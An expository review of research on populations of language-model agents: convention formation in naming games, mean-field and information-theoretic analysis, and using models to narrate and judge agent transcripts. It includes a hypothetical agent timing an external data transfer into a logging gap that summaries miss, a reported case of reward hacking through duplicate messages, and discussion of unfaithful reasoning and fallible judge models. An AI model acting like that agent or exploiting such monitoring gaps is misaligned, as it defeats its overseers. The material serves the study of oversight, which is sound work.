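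The number of agents also matters. Under the majority rule, the group moves towards whichever option more than half of the agents hold, so the option that starts with a majority usually wins. If each agent independently has a 0.55 probability of starting with A, then A begins in the minority about 38% of the time among nine agents, but less than 0.1% of the time among 1,000. A team of nine will therefore often settle on B, while a population of 1,000 almost never will, even though the agents and their rule are identical. Anyone who tested only the team would conclude that the outcome was largely random.

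### Conventions among 24 language models

Language-model agents behave in much the same way in the naming game, a standard experiment in which pairs of agents try to choose the same name. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) uses populations of 24 agents. At each step, two random agents each pick one of ten letters. Both gain points if the letters match and lose points if they don't. Each agent's prompt lists its last five games but doesn't mention a population, so the agent has a reason to match its next partner but not to bring about general agreement.

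With three of the four models, the whole population settled on one letter by population round 15. Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. A population round gives each agent about the same number of games whatever the size of the group. Populations of up to 200 agents reached agreement about as quickly.

Some letters won much more often than others. When agents could pick from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly preferred A from their first game, so A always won. When agents running on Llama 2 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked from ten letters that did not include A, they showed no significant preference in their first game, but their populations still favoured certain letters.

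Ashery and colleagues traced this effect in games with only two letters, M and Q. In the first game, agents showed no significant preference. They almost always kept a letter that had just matched (99.4% of the time) and dropped one that hadn't (97.3%). A preference for M appeared in the third game. After one sequence of two failed games, agents chose M with probability 0.85, but after the same sequence with the letters swapped, they chose Q with probability 0.45. Agents therefore matched on M slightly more often, and each match made further matches on M more likely.

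This finding qualifies the claim that a group can be biased when its members are not. The agents were unbiased only while their memories were empty. Their responses to certain histories were always biased, and a researcher could have found this without running a population, by testing a single agent with every possible history. The usual way of testing a model, with one question and no history, misses this bias. Even the full set of responses wouldn't be enough to predict the group's outcome, because the outcome also depends on which histories the other agents produce.

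### From 3 agents to 10,000

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) examined how these effects change with group size. The agents chose between two words. The researchers picked eleven word pairs that language models are known to treat unequally, and tested four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Qwen QwQ-32B and Phi-4. All agents in a population ran on the same model.

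Calling a language model for every choice of 10,000 agents would be too expensive, so the researchers measured each model's behaviour in advance. With two words and a memory of five games, an agent's memory has only 1,365 possible states. For each state, they gave the model the matching prompt and recorded the probability that it would produce each word. The simulated agents then chose words according to these probabilities, without further calls to the model. In direct comparisons, the results closely matched those of populations that called the model for every choice.

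Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference the agents already had, or create one where they had none. Individual Llama agents, for example, preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Individual tendencies also poorly predicted differences between models. All four models had nearly the same individual tendency on "her" and "his", yet Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations converged on "his". The words served only as labels in the game, so these results don't mean that the groups formed opinions about people.

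Larger groups were more predictable. The table shows how often GPT-4o populations settled on "African" when the alternative was "White", a pair on which individual agents were neutral.

| Number of agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Two agents were enough to make the outcome certain for Llama with "short" and "tall", but Qwen needed about 10,000 with "Black" and "White". No standard number of agents therefore makes a test safe to generalize from. For two word pairs, large Llama populations often failed to agree, although smaller ones had agreed.

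### A model without individual agents

Flint and colleagues used a group-level model to explain these results. Such a model predicts the group's behavior from shares or averages, without following individual agents. Theirs is a mean-field model, which replaces the particular agents that each agent meets with the average of the whole population. The formula $3x^2-2x^3$ is a very small example, with one share and one rule.

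The full model needs a share for every memory state. If $s_k$ is the share of agents in state $k$, then

$$\text{rate of change of } s_k = \sum_{i,j} T_{ij \to k}\, s_i s_j - s_k$$

Here $T_{ij \to k}$ is the probability that an agent in state $i$ moves to state $k$ after a game with an agent in state $j$. The researchers calculate it from the table of measured word probabilities. The sum counts the agents arriving in state $k$, and subtracting $s_k$ accounts for those that leave it when they play. There are 1,365 of these equations, regardless of population size.

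The model predicts where the shares will end up by finding the fixed points, the mixtures that no longer change. In the majority example these are 0%, 50% and 100%, but 50% is unstable because a small lead grows by about half in each round. In the naming game, the fixed points that matter are usually complete agreement on one word or on the other. For most language models and word pairs, either only one is stable, or both are stable but the population's starting mixture leads to the same one. For Llama with "less" and "more", neither is stable, which explains why large populations never settled. This would be very hard to discover by reading the agents' transcripts one by one.

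This kind of model ignores chance, so it gets more accurate as the population grows and chance averages out. Charts, by contrast, get longer, and re-runs take more computation. When the population is evenly split, the share of A in the majority example typically differs from the formula's prediction by about 17 percentage points per round with nine agents, 1.6 points with 1,000, and 0.05 points with a million. In the simulations of *Indirect tipping* (2026), the share of agents that must stubbornly promote a rival convention to overturn an established one also approached the mean-field prediction as the population grew.

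Joint actions are impossible to list because their number grows exponentially with the number of agents. Memory states present a similar problem, since their number grows exponentially with the size of each agent's memory. With two words and ten remembered games instead of five, there would be about 1.4 million memory states, and with ten letters and five games, about 10 billion. Agents that write free text have no manageable list of states. Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices, and larger groups again became more biased. However, the longer messages made the simulations more demanding to run and limited the group sizes they could explore.

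### Luck in small groups and bias in large ones

A mean-field model can't explain why one small group chose a particular word, and sometimes that choice is largely chance. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026), GPT-4o agents chose between the names "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied from run to run in groups of eight, but "Cat" won consistently in groups of 800 because the agents had a weak bias towards it.

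Tanaka explains this with a simple model in which each agent assigns a probability to every name. A speaker draws one name according to its probabilities, and the listener shifts its own probabilities slightly towards that name. Even if all agents are exactly undecided between two names, a speaker has to say one of them. The listener treats this arbitrary choice as evidence and becomes slightly more likely to say the same name to someone else. If speakers could pass on their probabilities instead, everyone would hear "50–50" and stay undecided. Tanaka calls this spread of arbitrary choices memetic drift, after genetic drift, in which a gene variant can spread through a population by chance.

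Drift matters less in larger populations and when each message contains more than one sampled name. It matters more, relative to any bias, when agents adapt strongly to each message. So the right explanation for why a group settled on a name depends on the group's size. If eight agents settle on "Dog", the explanation lies in who said what in the first few rounds, and another run from the same start might well have produced "Cat". If 800 agents settle on "Cat", the weak bias explains the result and the early messages hardly matter.

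Tanaka also proposes using drift as a baseline. Copying can lead hundreds of agents to use the same phrase or plan even if nobody had a reason to prefer it. An investigator who finds such agreement should therefore check how much agreement copying alone would produce before concluding that the agents reasoned their way to it or that someone gave an order.

### Long lists, mixed models and networks

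These models rest on assumptions that real populations may not meet. One is that the agents' rule stays the same as the population grows. De Marzo, Castellano and García tested agents that see the opinions of the whole group instead of meeting one partner at a time. They found that an agent adopts the majority opinion with probability

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\tanh(\beta m) + 1]$$

where $m$ is the majority's lead, from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent follows it. At an even split the probability is one half, and it rises as the lead grows. If $\beta$ is above 1, the corresponding mean-field equation predicts agreement in groups of every size. Yet groups of Llama-3-70B agents stopped agreeing above about 50 members. More capable models still agreed at the largest sizes in the tests, around 1,000.

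*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) resolves the conflict by showing that $\beta$ has to fall as the group grows, and attributes this to the agents' perception of the group. The equation is correct, but a researcher who measured $\beta$ with 20 agents and used it for 200 could make a completely wrong prediction. This problem doesn't arise in the pairwise naming game, where each agent remembers five games whatever the group's size, but it probably would on a shared message board that gets longer as agents join.

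Another assumption is that the agents are interchangeable. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed agents running on three sizes of the Gemma 4 model. If model size made no difference, the largest model's preferred label should have won a third of the time. It won most often in all 16 combinations of group size and memory length, and its share of wins rose from 40–50% with the shortest memory to 70–80% with the longest. Group size, from 3 to 24 agents, made little difference. A mean-field model can handle such a mixture by keeping separate shares for each type and giving each type its own strength of influence, but the researcher must know the types and have measured them, which is hard when other companies own some of the agents.

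The simplest models also assume that every agent can meet every other, and it is unclear how much this matters. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated 10,000 agents and found that a standard measure of how well a network is connected did not explain the outcome. Populations built from four of the eight models it tested confidently adopted false claims. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) claims the opposite in its title and extends the mean-field equations of the naming game to networks. The studies use different tasks, so each may be right about its own. Researchers who want to predict a new population still have to find out whether topology matters there.

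Perhaps the most demanding assumption of group-level models is that somebody has already chosen the right variable. In the naming game, the designers supply two words and count them. If agents on a network began to trade passwords, a model that tracked the share using "her" or "his" would still predict that share correctly but miss the more important behaviour. The task charts of Boggess and colleagues have the same weakness, because they leave out any behaviour that nobody has listed.

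These models also don't represent individual agents. The coordinator among 10,000 agents makes up 0.01% of the population, and the equations treat a share that small as practically zero. That approximation fails if all the other agents read the coordinator's messages. A researcher who already knows about the coordinator can add it as a separate type, but a mean-field model won't reveal that it exists. The models can therefore be good enough for predicting where a population is heading, but not for deciding which agent to switch off.

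### Coordination measured in bits

Researchers use information measures to test whether a group is more than a collection of separate agents. These measures require only a record of what the agents did, whereas mean-field models require knowing how the agents choose. The unit is the bit, the amount of information gained from the result of a fair coin toss.

Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin, and a lamp lights up if the results differ. Knowing one result doesn't help you predict whether the lamp is lit, but knowing both lets you predict it with certainty. The agents together provide one bit of information about the lamp that neither provides alone, which is called synergy. If both agents instead look at the same coin and the lamp lights up on heads, each agent provides the whole bit alone and the other adds nothing, which is called redundancy.

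Partial information decomposition separates these cases. It splits the information that two agents' actions, $X_1$ and $X_2$, provide about an outcome $Y$ into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

Here Red is redundancy, Syn is synergy, and $\text{Un}_1$ and $\text{Un}_2$ are the information that only agent 1 and only agent 2 provide. The data yield three equations for these four unknowns, so the researcher has to choose a definition for one of them. A common choice sets redundancy to the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$, the information each agent provides on its own. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, want researchers to call behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. They admit that no definition of redundancy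 is best for every purpose, and that the theory doesn't determine what counts as a part, an outcome or the right timescale.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies these measures to a guessing game. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each propose a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the sum swings back and forth past the target, so they do better if some adjust a lot and others only a little. Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which each agent had an invented personality, and 200 in which agents with personalities also had to think about what the others might do.

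One of the tests compares how well the group's current error $V_t$ predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses $X_{k,t}$ predict it:

$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

A positive score indicates synergy. When the groups were tested separately, only about 3.5% had a significant result at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. When they were pooled, the probability of such results arising by chance was below $10^{-16}$. The test can therefore show that groups of this kind tend to coordinate, but it can hardly detect coordination in a single group, which is usually all an investigator has.

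The groups with plain instructions also showed synergy, but only the agents told to think about one another developed stable joint behaviour. Success rates didn't differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. Synergy is therefore a sign that agents' actions depend on one another, but it isn't enough to show that they are cooperating usefully.

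Estimating these quantities takes a lot of data. Recording each guess only as high or low still gives two agents 16 possible combinations of current and next guesses, and a 15-round game provides only 14 observations. With so few observations, random gaps look like structure and make the estimates too high. Riedl corrected for this bias and compared the results with shuffled records, but could still compute the measures only for pairs and triples of agents. For all ten agents, the current and next guesses have about a million combinations.

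The number of parts in the decomposition grows even faster. Two agents give four parts, four agents give 166, and six give more than 7.8 million. Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more variables, and recommend analysing small subsets or calculating a single summary of the balance between synergy and redundancy. A computer could analyse every pair among 1,200 agents, but it would still need a long record, and the agents' behaviour would have to stay roughly the same throughout.

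The score $S$ has another problem in large groups. Recording the group's error only as high or low limits the first term to at most one bit. If each guess provides 0.01 bits about the next error, ten agents reduce the score by 0.1 bits, but 1,200 agents reduce it by 12, making it negative whatever they do. Riedl notes that overlapping information can hide real synergy in this way. This flaw is tolerable with ten agents but makes the test useless with 1,200 similar ones.

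The information measures also fail to detect a convention that is already established. Once every agent in the naming game uses the same word, the record no longer varies, and all the measures fall to zero. A record that began after the agreement would therefore show no synergy, even though a universal convention that nobody planned is about as clear a case of emergent behaviour as there is.

### A year of posts on Chirper.ai

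Agents outside the laboratory are not limited to two words. Chirper.ai is a social network where every account is a language-model agent. According to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), human users create the agents with a short description, and the platform runs them on a pool of different models. The population is open and has no common task, so it is much closer to the difficult case than any of the experiments.

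*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 of these agents, from April 2023 to May 2024. The agents tended to follow others that already posted similar things, and they drifted away from the descriptions their creators had given them. The similarity between agents connected by a follow increased about sixfold in a year, and it rose significantly even among 4,805 agents that had started without a description.

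Hashemi and Macy regard this as consistent with social influence, and they may well be right. But they also found that an automatic detector identified the posts as AI-written more easily over time, which suggests that writing style was changing across the whole platform. Connected agents could have become more alike only because all the agents were becoming more alike. Comparing them with unconnected agents over the same period would help separate the two explanations.

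Information about an agent's neighbours also modestly improved predictions of its views. Hashemi and Macy trained a model to predict whether an agent was well or ill disposed towards humans. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the model's score rose from 80.1 with the agent's description alone to 83.3 with the neighbours' posts and opinions added. For political leaning, the score rose from 64.2 to 69.2. These gains are evidence that a description of the agent alone leaves something out, but they don't suggest that the group's influence far outweighs the agent's own characteristics.

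Some topics, such as #KillAllHumans, had little connection with the descriptions. This makes them candidates for emergent behaviour, but the models may have learned such stories from their training data. Running the same agents in isolation would help distinguish these explanations, and Hashemi and Macy describe their study as descriptive, not causal. Their finding on toxic posts is more useful for identifying the agents responsible. About 31% of the agents wrote at least one toxic post, and most of these posts came from many moderately toxic agents, so banning the few worst accounts would have left most of them in place.

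### Whether groups need methods of their own

Results like these led Ferrarotti and colleagues to argue that the collective behaviour of language models needs its own theory and methods. They borrow from an old debate in psychology over whether character or circumstances determine what people do. For a language-model agent, character corresponds to what it learned in training, and circumstances to the messages in its context. Ferrarotti and colleagues call their approach interactionist because they expect that explaining a group requires both. They want to combine this theory with causal experiments, information measures and a "sociology of machines", which would study how roles, incentives and norms develop among agents.

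The strongest objection that Ferrarotti and colleagues discuss comes from La Malfa and colleagues, who think researchers should apply the established principles of multi-agent systems more carefully instead of inventing new frameworks. La Malfa and colleagues argue that language models have no native social behaviour and that many failures of language-model groups come from misalignment between the agents. Ferrarotti and colleagues reply that they are asking different questions, because they want to know how influence spreads among agents that start with prior knowledge, regardless of how those agents were designed or trained.

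The naming-game results partly support both sides. Flint and colleagues used mathematics from statistical physics, and it worked well without a new paradigm. But the standard naming-game model, in which each agent has a fixed bias, predicts only that groups will strengthen existing preferences, not that they will create or reverse them. The old equations gave the right answers once the researchers had measured how the new agents respond to their histories. The results are therefore a stronger argument for careful measurement than for a separate science.

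Ferrarotti and colleagues also answer the objection that models trained on similar data will all behave alike, pointing out that even identical agents can produce different group outcomes. The experiments of Flint and colleagues support this for small groups, but in large populations that use a single model, every run that reaches agreement ends with the same word. Variety in a large population has to come from somewhere else, such as a mixture of models or different instructions.

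The interactionist programme includes tracing responsibility for harmful outcomes to particular agents, traits or patterns of interaction. In the majority example, responsibility can sensibly be traced only to the pattern. Replacing any one agent with another that follows the same rule changes nothing, but a large population stays divided for a long time if every agent asks one other instead of three, so the person who set that number is the one who can prevent the outcome.

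## Language models as narrators of what agents did

A language model narrator reads the agents' records and writes an account in ordinary language of what they did and why. Unlike every method described so far, this doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand what matters, such as which tasks to list or which variable to count. If some agents began to trade passwords, a narrator could report it even if nobody had thought to look for that. Narration needs only the transcripts, so it still works when the agents are no longer available.

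Models can also read far more than people can. A long transcript may have 50,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads), or about 37,500 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 3,000 hours to read 1,200 such transcripts, or a year and a half of full-time work. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026), a position paper, describes human interpretation of trajectories as slow, subjective and hard to scale. It calls for automated methods but says that current ones may not be very reliable.

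In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents live on a grid where they gather food, reproduce, die and leave written objects for later agents to read. The researchers considered the output too large to analyse by hand, so they built an "AI Anthropologist", which uses language models to label each agent's behaviour, describe the groups and study how the written objects develop. It works only from the logs and can't influence the agents.

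### Asking the agents

*Conversable Complexity*, a perspective paper from July 2026, makes the more ambitious argument that populations of language-model agents avoid a trade-off between how much a system's parts can do and how easy they are to understand. A cell in a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by a fixed rule, is easy to understand because anyone can look up its rule in a small table, but a single cell can do very little. Systems with complicated parts are usually too opaque to question. Language-model agents are complicated too, but they communicate in natural language, so a researcher can read what they write to one another and ask an agent why it did something or why it did nothing.

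The paper lists six sources of evidence about such agents. Four come from research on single models: observing how outputs vary with inputs, finding which parts of an input caused an output, looking for concepts in the network's internal activity, and tracing the circuits that carry out a computation. The fifth is asking an agent about its decisions or reading its reasoning, and the sixth is examining the traces that agents leave in their surroundings, such as shared files and tools. The paper warns that models can hide their reasoning or flatter the person asking, so researchers should check an agent's answers against other evidence.

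Even an honest agent can report only what it has information about. In the naming game of Ashery and colleagues, no prompt mentioned a population, so no agent could have explained why all 24 settled on the same letter. Someone still has to combine and interpret the agents' answers.

### From transcripts to hypotheses

A narration pipeline does this combining in several steps, which vary between pipelines. Each step can lose information that later steps can't recover.

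| Step | What happens | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Split | A program cuts long transcripts into pieces | The link between a cause in one piece and its effect in another |
| Summarize | A model condenses each piece or transcript | Exact times, file names and anything that seemed unimportant |
| Label | A model tags the behaviour in each passage | Behaviour that fits no label |
| Cluster | A model groups similar findings | Events that happened only once |
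| Join | A model compares findings across agents | Connections that the summaries no longer show |
| Hypothesize | A model proposes what happened and why | Less striking explanations that fit equally well |
| Check | A person or program returns to the raw record | Anything that no hypothesis mentions |

If a detail has a 0.9 chance of surviving each summary, it has a $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ chance of surviving four levels of summaries. If an explanation needs one such detail from each of two transcripts, both survive only 43% of the time, and for five transcripts the figure is 12%. A fact that appears in hundreds of transcripts has many more chances to survive. Summaries therefore tend to keep what many agents did and lose what only one did, which makes a single coordinator harder to find.

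The number of summary levels grows slowly with the population. If a model can merge 36 summaries into one, 1,200 transcripts need one level of individual summaries and two levels of merging, and 1.2 million transcripts need only two more levels. In this respect narration scales much better than re-running the system. But a final summary of 10,000 tokens has room for only about eight tokens on each of 1,200 agents, so it must leave out almost everything about almost every agent. Assuming that a detail has a 0.9 chance of surviving each level is therefore probably too optimistic.

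### A pattern that neither transcript shows

Suppose agent A maintains a server and announces on a shared board that logging will be off from 02:10 to 02:14. Agent B sends data to an outside storage service every morning at 06:00, and one evening it moves this job to 02:11. A summary of A's transcript might read "announced routine maintenance", and a summary of B's might read "rescheduled a daily transfer". Both summaries are accurate, and each transcript looks harmless on its own. Only someone who reads the two together can see that B moved the transfer into the four minutes when logging was off.

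A model that reads only the summaries can't find this pattern because the summaries omit the times. A model that reads both transcripts might find it, but 1,200 transcripts form 719,400 pairs. At 100,000 tokens per pair, checking every pair means reading each transcript 1,199 times, or about 72 billion tokens in total.

It takes much less computation to have an ordinary program extract every timestamp, file name and message number before any summarizing, and then list the agents that share one. But someone has to decide what the program should extract, and one of the main reasons to use narration was to avoid such decisions.

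### Emperors and duplicate diaries

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether machine-written accounts of agents' behaviour help people. They trained a language model, Qwen3-235B, to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers compete for territory and negotiate with one another. The model improved in one of two training runs, which together produced 6,400 trajectories. To learn how the model's play changed during training, the researchers based their main analysis on 900 trajectories from the successful run.

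One method used a chain of summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash shortened each trajectory from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then condensed the 36 summaries from each training batch into one of about 10,000 tokens. This left an average of fewer than 300 tokens per trajectory, about 0.6% of the original length. Claude Opus 4.5 read the batch summaries and proposed 14 hypotheses about what had changed.

The other method used a sparse autoencoder. As a language model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers $x$, called activations, which mean little to a person. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts $x$ into an even longer list,

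$$z = \text{ReLU}(Wx + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned numbers and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training pushes the network to keep most of $z$ at zero while still being able to reconstruct $x$ from it. As a result, each entry of $z$, called a feature, often responds to one recognizable thing, such as references to Napoleon.

Yan and colleagues used an autoencoder with about 262,000 features that was built for Gemma 3, a different model from the one that played. They ran the transcripts through Gemma and used its features as tags for the text. The features therefore describe what the player wrote, not what happened inside the player's network. They then calculated which features became more or less common during training. A language model described these features, rated how interesting they were and grouped related ones into Meta-Features.

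The summaries showed broad changes, such as more hostility towards Germany and fewer mistakes with the game's tools. The features showed language habits that the summaries mostly missed, including ultimatums, foreign languages and an imperial persona with royal titles.

The features also exposed a flaw in the training. The reward included 0.02 points for each message sent in certain phases, and the player learned to send duplicates. It also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A keyword search confirmed both habits. Another feature differed between the successful and failed runs starting at the sixth batch, three batches before their rewards diverged. The researchers looked at the text and found that this feature marked correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game. The player in the failed run never learned to use that tool correctly.

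### Hypotheses that people liked but couldn't use

Yan and colleagues had three developers of the Diplomacy environment rate their hypotheses without knowing which method had produced each one. Language models, and later 32 volunteers, then judged which of two short passages from the player's transcripts came from later in training, both with and without a hypothesis. The last column of the table averages the volunteers' published results, weighting each hypothesis equally.

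| Source of hypotheses | Average helpfulness rating (0–1) | Significantly helped language models | Helped volunteers | Average change in volunteers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.90 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 | −17 points |
| Single features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 | Not tested | – |
| Meta-Features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 | +9 points |

The published success rates, including the 90% for Meta-Features with language models, come from an easier version of the test, which mainly shows whether a description is clear enough to recognize the behaviour. If a hypothesis claimed that royal titles increase during training, the later passage came from text with royal titles, and the earlier one was random. The model could be right by picking the passage with the titles, even if they had not become more common. A harder version, which chose both passages at random, found a similar average improvement,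 which is reassuring.

Without a hypothesis, the volunteers were right 48% of the time, close to chance. A hypothesis about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised this to 100%, while one about increasing deception lowered it to 25%. Across all 18 hypotheses, the average change was less than one percentage point. Yan and colleagues conclude that most of the hypotheses from the summaries, and even features that seem interesting and helpful, may be "worse than useless" to people. The developers had rated the summaries' hypotheses highest, so expert approval was a poor guide to whether people could use them. Language models' results weren't a reliable guide either, since a hypothesis about foreign languages improved their accuracy by 34 points but reduced the volunteers' accuracy by 28.

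These results don't show that the hypotheses were false. Volunteers who could see a hypothesis gave only about eight answers for it, so the individual figures are rough. The passages had only 250 tokens, which is rarely enough to compare a promise with a later betrayal, and several pairs in the foreign-language test contained no foreign language. Three of the hypotheses that misled people described something becoming rarer, so readers had to choose the passage without it and may have chosen the one with it instead.

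The researchers also gave ten of the hypotheses to an untrained model as instructions, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a p-value of 0.006 for ten games with the instructions and ten without. If the published spreads are standard deviations, ten games of each kind give a p-value just above 0.05, and a value of 0.006 would require 20 of each. The result is promising but needs repeating.

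The study's thousands of transcripts came from separate seven-player games, so it shows that models can process a very large record, but not that they can connect the actions of thousands of agents that influence one another.

### One vocabulary for all agents

If one narrator writes "double-checked the result" and another writes "expressed doubt" for the same behaviour, counting either phrase across a population gives the wrong total for that behaviour. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a shared vocabulary of 10 actions, such as planning and executing, which they divide into 46 sub-actions and 120 finer labels. They developed it from 565 sentences in which researchers described their own agents.

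The tool goes through a transcript turn by turn, picks out phrases that indicate a behaviour, and labels each phrase at all three levels. If no finer label fits, it proposes a new one. For ambiguous phrases, it consults a library of similar cases that people have already decided. It then counts the labels, divides the run into phases and summarises each phase. Every label includes the exact quotation it is based on, so a reader can check it against the transcript.

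Gao and colleagues applied the tool to 100 transcripts from each of three systems. Two of the systems, SWE-Agent and HyperAgent, repair software, but "executing" made up 29.5% of SWE-Agent's labels and 17.3% of HyperAgent's. The labels also revealed a possible reason why one SWE-Agent run failed. The agent wrote that it should test its change, noted that it couldn't run a server to do so, and submitted the change anyway. In a sample of 32 runs, this sequence occurred in 4 of 16 failures and 1 of 16 successes. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time, so the sequence is worth investigating but hasn't been shown to cause failures.

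How much people and models agree depends strongly on the level of detail. The table shows kappa values for this agreement. The three columns use different samples, so small differences between them mean little.

| Level | Person and person | Person and model | Three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 0.81 | 0.66–0.79 | 0.76 |
| 46 sub-actions | 0.44 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.71 |
| 120 finer labels | 0.27 | 0.27–0.33 | 0.65 |

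On the finest labels, the models agreed with one another much more than they agreed with people or than people agreed among themselves. The models may agree because they share habits, not because they are correct. An investigator who has three models read the same record therefore shouldn't treat their readings as independent evidence. The "submit anyway" sequence relies on the finest labels, which are the least certain. Gao and colleagues conclude that their checks support comparing agents by broad actions, but that finer interpretations need further validation.

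The vocabulary may also miss emergent behaviour because, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, research papers may emphasize what agents are designed to do. It includes labels for sending messages to other agents, but a profile shows only how often an agent sent messages, not what those messages led to.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which researchers call a chain of thought. If agent B wrote that it was moving its transfer to avoid the morning rush, a narrator would probably report that as the reason. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes standard tests of such reasoning, in which researchers remove it, insert a mistake, rephrase it or replace it with filler, then see whether the answer changes. If removing the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model probably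 didn't need it. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test that changes the factor the model called decisive. A researcher would shift the rush to another time and see whether agent B still moved the transfer to 02:11.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) examined individual reasoning steps in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They had small Qwen3 models solve mathematics problems, then had the model finish the solution 50 times from each step. A step matters if it changes the probability that the model reaches its original answer. In one solution, two steps look almost the same because both are about whether the model has made an error. One left the probability unchanged, and the other raised it from about 52% to 94%.

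The next test was whether language models could find the important steps from the text alone. Only about 2% of the steps were important. The best model without special training scored one-ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task reached about half of that maximum when the solution was wrong, but only 10% to 20% when it was right. A language model that confidently identifies the turning point in a transcript may therefore have picked a sentence that made no difference.

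Du and colleagues also asked a model about everyday moral disputes, with and without a cue that suggested an answer. The model gave the suggested answer 37% of the time without the cue and 95% of the time with it. It wrote out its reasons with or without the cue, but the share of responses in which at least one reasoning step affected the answer fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it.

This model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and agents' work differs from short moral questions. In their review of other research, Du and colleagues note that models often follow a hint without mentioning it, but that their reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to do the task well. That is mildly encouraging for agents, whose long tasks often require reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models are more faithful than other models, but also that a model can appear faithful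 and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning omits a key factor. A narrator working only from that reasoning could not detect the omission.

### Models that judge other models

In most pipelines, language models also check the labels and hypotheses. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that one such judge gave the same verdict when repeated 98.2% of the time, but matched the built-in scoring of tau2-bench, a test for agents, only 56.2% of the time. The built-in scoring may be wrong too, but the result shows that a repeated verdict is weak evidence that the verdict is correct. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models and also found that very consistent judges often had a strong position bias, meaning that they favoured an answer because of its place in the order.

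The percentage of verdicts on which a judge and a person agree can also be misleading. If 90% of transcripts are harmless, a judge that calls every transcript harmless will be right 90% of the time, even though it can't recognize a harmful one. In *Reliability without Validity*, the raw percentages overstated the judges' ability by 33 to 41 points compared with a measure that corrects for chance. The older problem of judges preferring longer answers has almost disappeared, since none of the 21 models showed more than a slight preference for them. However, *BabelJudge* (2026) warns of a similar bias towards longer agent transcripts. It also lists two errors specific to judging agents: missing calls to tools that don't exist, and missing wrong values given to real tools.

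Judges do much better when they check agents' work against a list of specific requirements. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 used such a list and agreed with people on 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of about 0.9. *iPrefBench* (2026), which also used a list, reports nearly the same agreement on 100 agent transcripts. These results suggest that a model can reliably determine whether an agent asked for a delivery date, but they aren't evidence that it can determine why 1,200 agents went wrong.

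Even a judge that is right 96% of the time produces many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose 12 of 1,200 agents broke a rule. The judge would flag 11 or 12 of them, along with about 48 agents that broke no rule, so about four in five of its flags would be false. It would still be useful, because a person could read the 60 flagged transcripts in about 150 hours instead of spending 3,000 hours on all of them.

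Giving judges tools to open files and run code may help. But according to *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), earlier research measured only the average accuracy of such judges, so it is unclear whether they are still prone to problems such as confirmation bias.

### Checking the story against other data

An investigator may have two explanations of why agent B moved its transfer. B's own account is that it wanted to avoid the morning rush. An outside narrator that has read both transcripts may conclude that B wanted to avoid the logs. The narrator's account uses more of the record than B's, but both are interpretations of text. The board's access log can show whether B opened A's notice before moving the transfer. If B hadn't opened it, the narrator's explanation is probably wrong. If B had, re-runs without the notice can show whether B would have moved the transfer anyway.

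Outside data can also show who wrote the text. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examines Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where viral posts led to headlines about emergent AI consciousness. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most popular screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site. Anyone with the right access key could post as any registered agent. A language model that read these posts could have written a fluent explanation of behaviour that was not the agents' own.

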